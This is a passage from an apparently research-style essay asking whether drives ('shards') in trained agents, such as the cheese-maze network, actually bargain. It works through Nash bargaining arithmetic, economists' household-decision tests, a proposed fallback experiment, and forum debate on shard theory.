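If the corner drive's fallback is 0, we need to maximise (u₁ − d₁)u₂ on the curve. Setting the derivative to zero gives

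2u₁² − d₁u₁ − 1 = 0

When d₁ is also 0, u₁ and u₂ are both 0.71. When d₁ is 0.5, u₁ is about 0.84 and u₂ is about 0.54. A weighted sum on a circle is largest where the two utilities are in the same ratio as the weights, so weights of 0.61 and 0.39 would select the same plan as d₁ = 0.5.

| Fallbacks (cheese, corner) | Plan selected | Weights that select the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50 |
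| 0.25, 0 | 0.77, 0.64 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.84, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.39 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Someone who saw only one of these choices could describe it as a weighted sum. Bargaining explains where the weights come from. When the cheese drive has a better fallback, it has less to gain from agreement, so its weight rises. Improving both fallbacks equally changes nothing here, because the set of plans is symmetrical.

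Unlike a fixed-weight sum, bargaining also gives the same result when one drive's utilities are rescaled. If we double every utility for the cheese drive, the plan that maximizes an equal-weight sum moves from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.89, 0.45) in the original units. Nash's rule still selects the original plan, because doubling one drive's gains doubles the product for every plan. Agents that add their modules' values are sensitive to scale, which is why multiplying one module's rewards by ten harmed the simulated rabbit.

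### How economists test for shifting weights

Economists have the same difficulty with families: they see what a household buys but not how its members reach decisions. *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions* (Chiappori and Mazzocco, 2017) reviews models in which a couple's choices are efficient. Such a couple behaves as if maximising a weighted sum of the two partners' utilities, and Nash bargaining is a special case. If the weights never change, the couple looks like a single decision maker.

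To detect changing weights, economists look for distribution factors, which are variables that may affect each partner's power but affect neither the partners' preferences nor the household's budget. Divorce law can be one. After a House of Lords decision in 2000, courts in England moved from separate ownership toward equal division of assets on divorce. This could change decisions even in couples who stay together, by changing what each partner would have after a separation.

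Chiappori and Mazzocco report that who earns the income affects what households do even when total income is the same, which a single fixed set of preferences can't explain. But these models assume only that couples reach efficient decisions, by whatever process, so evidence that the weights change doesn't show that the partners negotiate.

### A fallback test for agents

A researcher could run the same kind of test on an agent by changing a drive's fallback while keeping the available options the same. Suppose a maze has several exits that satisfy the cheese drive and the corner drive to different degrees. If the agent hasn't left after thirty steps, the environment moves it to a holding room. The room is empty in some mazes and contains a little cheese in others, and the agent has learned what happens when time runs out.

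If the drives bargain, putting cheese in the holding room should shift the agent's choice toward exits that favour the cheese drive, even if the agent always leaves in time. Putting something there that serves the corner drive should shift the choice toward exits that favour the corner drive. If the weights depend only on what the exits offer, neither change should affect the choice.

The cheese in the holding room could also trigger the cheese drive directly. To check for this, the researcher should compare this case with one where the same cheese is in the same place, but the room is sealed and time limits lead somewhere else. The picture would contain the same cheese cue, but the fallback would differ.

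The chance of running out of time must also be equal for every exit. Suppose the agent fails to reach the cheese exit 30% of the time and the corner exit 10% of the time. Raising the holding room's value by 0.5 would add 0.15 to the expected value of trying for the cheese exit but only 0.05 for the corner exit. An agent with a single goal would then shift toward the cheese exit without any bargaining.

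Two traders can fail to agree by walking away, but it is less clear what counts as a failure to agree inside a network, which always produces logits. The closest equivalent in this maze would be the agent going back and forth between exits until time runs out. If conflict between the drives never causes such delays, the holding room is a fallback for the agent but not an outcome of disagreement between its drives.

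### How a gate could mimic bargaining

Even a clear change in the agent's choices wouldn't prove that its drives bargain, because a gate could read the fallback. On the quarter-circle, an agent could give the cheese drive a weight of

0.50 + 0.22d₁

and the corner drive the rest. For cheese fallbacks of 0, 0.25 and 0.5, with the corner's fallback at zero, this selects plans within about 0.01 of Nash's. One multiplicative neuron could supply the changing part of the weight.

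Changing the set of options would distinguish this particular gate from Nash's rule. Suppose the best plans lie on the straight line u₁ + u₂ = 1 and the cheese drive's fallback is 0.5. Nash's rule selects (0.75, 0.25), but the gate still gives the cheese drive a weight of 0.61, so it selects (1, 0). The only weighted sum that Nash's outcome maximises is the equal-weight one, which is the same for every plan on this line, so the fallback determines the plan without changing the weights. A more complicated gate could take the options as input as well as the fallback and select a different plan. With no limit on its complexity, it could match Nash's rule everywhere.

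*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two ways to derive a solution. One starts from a model of the negotiation, and the other from general properties that the outcome should have. A network could produce outcomes with those properties without containing anything like a negotiation.

Matveenko describes a simple procedure that could do this. Start with any two weights and find the efficient outcome at which the weighted gains are equal. Then replace the weights with those for which that outcome maximises the weighted sum, and repeat. If the efficient outcomes satisfy u₁^1.5 + u₂^1.5 = 1 and the ratio of the weights starts at 4, the ratio becomes 0.5, 1.41, 0.84 and then 1.09, approaching 1, which gives Nash's outcome. On the quarter-circle, the ratio would alternate between 4 and ¼ forever. Each step depends only on the current weights and the available outcomes, so neither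 party has to predict what the other will do.

Evidence for bargaining therefore has to come from inside the network. A researcher could look for activity in the cheese drive that represents how the corner drive would respond at a later junction, then change that activity without changing the corner drive. If this changes the cheese drive's push at the current junction, the cheese drive is using the prediction.

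Ordinary planning could also produce this result, since an agent benefits from predicting its own later moves. Stronger evidence would be that the cheese drive concedes now only when it predicts a concession in return. For example, it might push less at a fork where little cheese is at stake if it predicts that the corner drive will then push less at a fork with more cheese. If the researcher changes the prediction so that the corner drive never concedes, the cheese drive should stop conceding too.

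Such an exchange would be difficult for the original cheese-maze network because it has no memory. An earlier concession by one drive could affect its later choices only if the picture of the maze showed a record of it. Training could still build in a fixed habit that looks like an exchange. A language model can read its earlier output, so a written plan could serve as a record, but the plan wouldn't show that separate drives had negotiated it.

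### Do shards negotiate?

People who discuss shard theory disagree about how literally to take its language of bids and coalitions. LawrenceC's December 2022 summary describes shards that make bids to a planner but, by default, don't plan or search themselves. They use whatever strategies reinforcement has taught them. If drawing the planner's attention to a juice pouch has never led to juice, a juice-shard is no more likely to try it than any other random action. Such a shard can't work out how another shard would respond to a threat or a concession, though reinforcement could teach it a habit that resembles making one.

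A commenter who had written about minds as collections of subagents thought the two pictures had much in common. In that work, a mind might learn that anger often leads to harm, and reinforcement would then strengthen a rule that blocks anger by producing confusion. The learned rule is enough to explain the behaviour, though it can eventually look as if a "confusion" subagent wants to stop the anger.

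Competition and coalitions don't need strategy either. *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) treats shards as loosely connected circuits that compete by passing through a normalising function such as softmax. It suggests that a coalition might form when the early part of one circuit also activates another circuit. Suppose two drives have inputs of 1.0 and 0.9, and each adds half of its activity to the other's input. They settle at about 1.93 and 1.87, roughly twice their separate levels. They form a coalition, in a useful sense, through mutual excitation alone.

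The same post raises the more basic difficulty that a network might do most of its processing in one tightly connected circuit, with each reward changing the probabilities of all actions at once. There would then be no separate parties to bargain. According to the post, the evidence is mixed, because features in image networks are closely intertwined but some circuits in transformers are easier to separate.

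Other accounts allow for more sophisticated shards. The forum's reference entry, *Shard Theory*, suggests that negotiation between shards could help explain akrasia (acting against one's better judgement) and changes in values after moral reflection. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* presents it as certain that human shards have access to one another's plans and to commitment devices, but gives no evidence for this.

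A reader of that post asked what stops someone from explaining any behaviour by saying a shard bid for it. The reader suggested that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted and close to maximising expected utility, and the post's author basically agreed. That assumption would make the theory easier to refute, but it conflicts with LawrenceC's account, in which shards don't plan by default. Unlike farsighted shards, shards that only repeat reinforced strategies could at most behave as if they were bargaining.

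Some participants in these discussions doubt that any sophisticated game theory happens between shards, even in the brain. Others object that the theory starts with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining how reflexes become negotiators. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one contributor recalls doubting that the shard picture would last, because a more agentic shard or group of shards would eventually take control. In a weighted sum, that shard's weight would approach one and the others' would approach zero. Changing the other shards' fallbacks would then have no effect, and the agent would look like a single decision maker.

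"Bids" and "coalitions" can be useful terms for ordinary addition and gating, but saying that drives negotiate is a stronger claim, and the evidence so far doesn't support it for trained networks. None of the maze or language-model experiments described earlier changed a drive's fallback while holding the options fixed, and none found that one drive's computation predicted how another would respond.
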